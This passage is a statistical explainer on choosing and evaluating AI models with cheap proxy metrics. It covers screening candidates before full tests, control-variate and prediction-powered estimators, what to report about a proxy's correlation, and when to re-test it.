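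Choosing a model by proxy still helps a great deal. The truly best of the 25 models is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the model the proxy picks is on average about 0.4 standard deviations worse. Even a proxy with a correlation of 0.37 would find a model about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, while a random choice would gain nothing on average.

Adding candidates increases both the real gain and the amount by which the proxy overstates it. With 100 models, the winner is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 2.0 above it on the target. These figures hold for candidates that resemble the population in which the team measured r. If someone tuned the candidates to raise the proxy, the winner may be no better than average on the target, an example of Goodhart's law.

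### Screening before the full test

The team can run three full tests, so it doesn't have to trust the proxy's first choice. It can use the proxy for screening, sending only the highest scorers to the full test. The table shows roughly what this achieves with 25 candidates and r = 0.8, assuming the full test has no noise.

| Models sent to the full test | Chance that the best of the 25 is among them | Average lead on the target of the model chosen |
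|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.85 |
| 5 | 85% | 1.9 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.97 |

Three tests recover about 70% of what the team would lose by relying on the proxy alone. A proxy that is too unreliable to identify the best model can therefore still be good enough to shorten the list of models.

If a team tests only the top three of 25 candidates, the cutoff falls between two models that are typically only 0.2 standard deviations apart on the proxy. At that distance, the proxy ranks the better model higher just 57% of the time. If the fourth model is cheaper to run or comes from a different family, the team loses little by testing it in place of the third.

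When a team screens models with a proxy and fully tests only those with the highest proxy scores, it never learns which good models it rejected. One remedy is to add a randomly chosen rejected model to each round of full tests. Over several rounds, these extra results let the team re-estimate the correlation across the whole range of candidates. The top-scoring models alone can't provide this estimate because their proxy scores are so similar.

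### Combining the proxy with a few target measurements

A proxy can also save money when the team needs an unbiased measurement of one particular model. Suppose that people have rated 100 of a model's outputs and the average rating is 7.0. The proxy averages 0.52 on those 100 outputs but 0.50 on all 10,000 outputs that the model produced. The rated sample was slightly easier than usual, so 7.0 is probably a little too high. The control variate estimator corrects for this:

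estimate = z̄ − β(x̄ − μ)

Here z̄ is the average rating, x̄ is the proxy's average on the rated outputs and μ is its average on all outputs. The weight β is the number of rating points that correspond to one unit of the proxy. With β = 10, the estimate is 7.0 − 10 × 0.02 = 6.8.

If the people rated a random sample, x̄ equals μ on average, so the correction adds no bias for any fixed β, however poor the proxy. Its effect on the random error follows from the variance of the estimate with n ratings:

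variance = (σ_z² − 2β·cov(x, z) + β²σ_x²) / n

The best choice is β = cov(x, z)/σ_x², which gives

variance = (1 − r²) σ_z² / n

A proxy with r = 0.3 lowers the variance by 9%, so 91 ratings with the proxy give the same precision as 100 without it. The reduction is 25% with r = 0.5 and 64% with r = 0.8. In practice the team estimates β from the rated outputs, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as n grows.

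The r in this formula is the correlation between ratings and proxy scores over the outputs of one model. It is usually far below the system-level correlation, so a metric with a system-level correlation of 0.9 will usually save much less than 81% of the ratings. Differences in difficulty between inputs made the correlation over all outputs misleading for ranking models, but they are useful here because they are part of the random error that the correction removes.

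Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used control variates to evaluate language systems in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. This saved only 7 to 13% of the cost of human ratings on summarization and question answering, about what a correlation of 0.3 between the metric and the ratings would give. They also proved that no other unbiased estimator could do better with the same metric and ratings. Larger savings would need better metrics or less noisy human judgments.

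Automatic judgments have improved since then because language models can now rate outputs. Researchers commonly use such ratings in prediction-powered inference, a version of the same idea that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It averages a model's predicted ratings over a large unlabelled set and adds the average error of the predictions on a small labelled set. This amounts to a control variate with β = 1, and its confidence intervals remain valid even when the predictions are bad. If ratings and predictions have equal spread, however, the variance is 2(1 − r) times that of the ratings alone, so the predictions make the estimate worse whenever r is below 0.5. A later variant, PPI++, therefore chooses β from the data. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau and colleagues, 2024) used these methods to evaluate models and increased the effective number of human labels by up to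 50%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

### What to report, and what to ask for

A claim that a proxy works needs enough detail for a reader to check it against their own decision. Each of these items guards against a particular error:

- Say what each point in the correlation is, and which decision the proxy should support. A correlation across occupations or outputs within a model says little about which model to choose.
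- Give the number of models and of model families, the spread of their scores, and a plot with one point per model. These expose outliers, range restriction and a trend that exists only between families.
- Report pair accuracy for several sizes of gap, including the gap at which people normally make the decision. A single coefficient hides failures on close pairs behind successes on easy ones.
- Include a confidence interval that resamples models as well as inputs, or whole families if the models are related. Otherwise a lucky handful of models can pass for strong evidence.
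- Say how many proxies the researchers tried, and give the result on models or tasks that played no part in the choice. The score of the best of 80 candidates is too high without this step.
- Measure the target more than once on at least some models. A low correlation may come from a noisy target, and a team could reject a good proxy because of it.
- Compare the proxy with what the team already knows, such as model size or scores on existing tests, since a proxy may only repeat that information.
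- If the team intends to improve models by raising the proxy, show what happened to the target when somebody did so, separately for each method. Existing models can't reveal whether the improvement carries over.

A published coefficient with none of this detail can justify trying the proxy as a screen, where full tests will catch some of its mistakes, but not dropping the full tests.

### When to test again

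Evidence that a proxy works can become outdated, so a team should repeat the comparison with the costly metric when it adopts a new model family or training method, when its candidates become more alike than the models originally tested, and when it starts to optimise the proxy. A proxy also needs replacing when nearly all candidates score close to the maximum, because its scores no longer distinguish them.

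The measures can also change. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group moved its index to a different statistical model on November 4, 2026, to get better uncertainty estimates. A correlation computed with the old index may not hold for the new one. The target can change too. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the work test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so average scores from before and after the change cover different sets of tasks.

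Routine full tests can provide much of the evidence for a re-test. Suppose a proxy is supposed to order 80% of pairs correctly, and a team has collected ten pairs of fully tested models, with no model in more than one pair and score gaps like those in the original study. If the proxy still worked that well, it would order five or fewer pairs correctly only about 3% of the time. A result that poor is reason enough to stop using the proxy until somebody has measured its correlation with the full test again.
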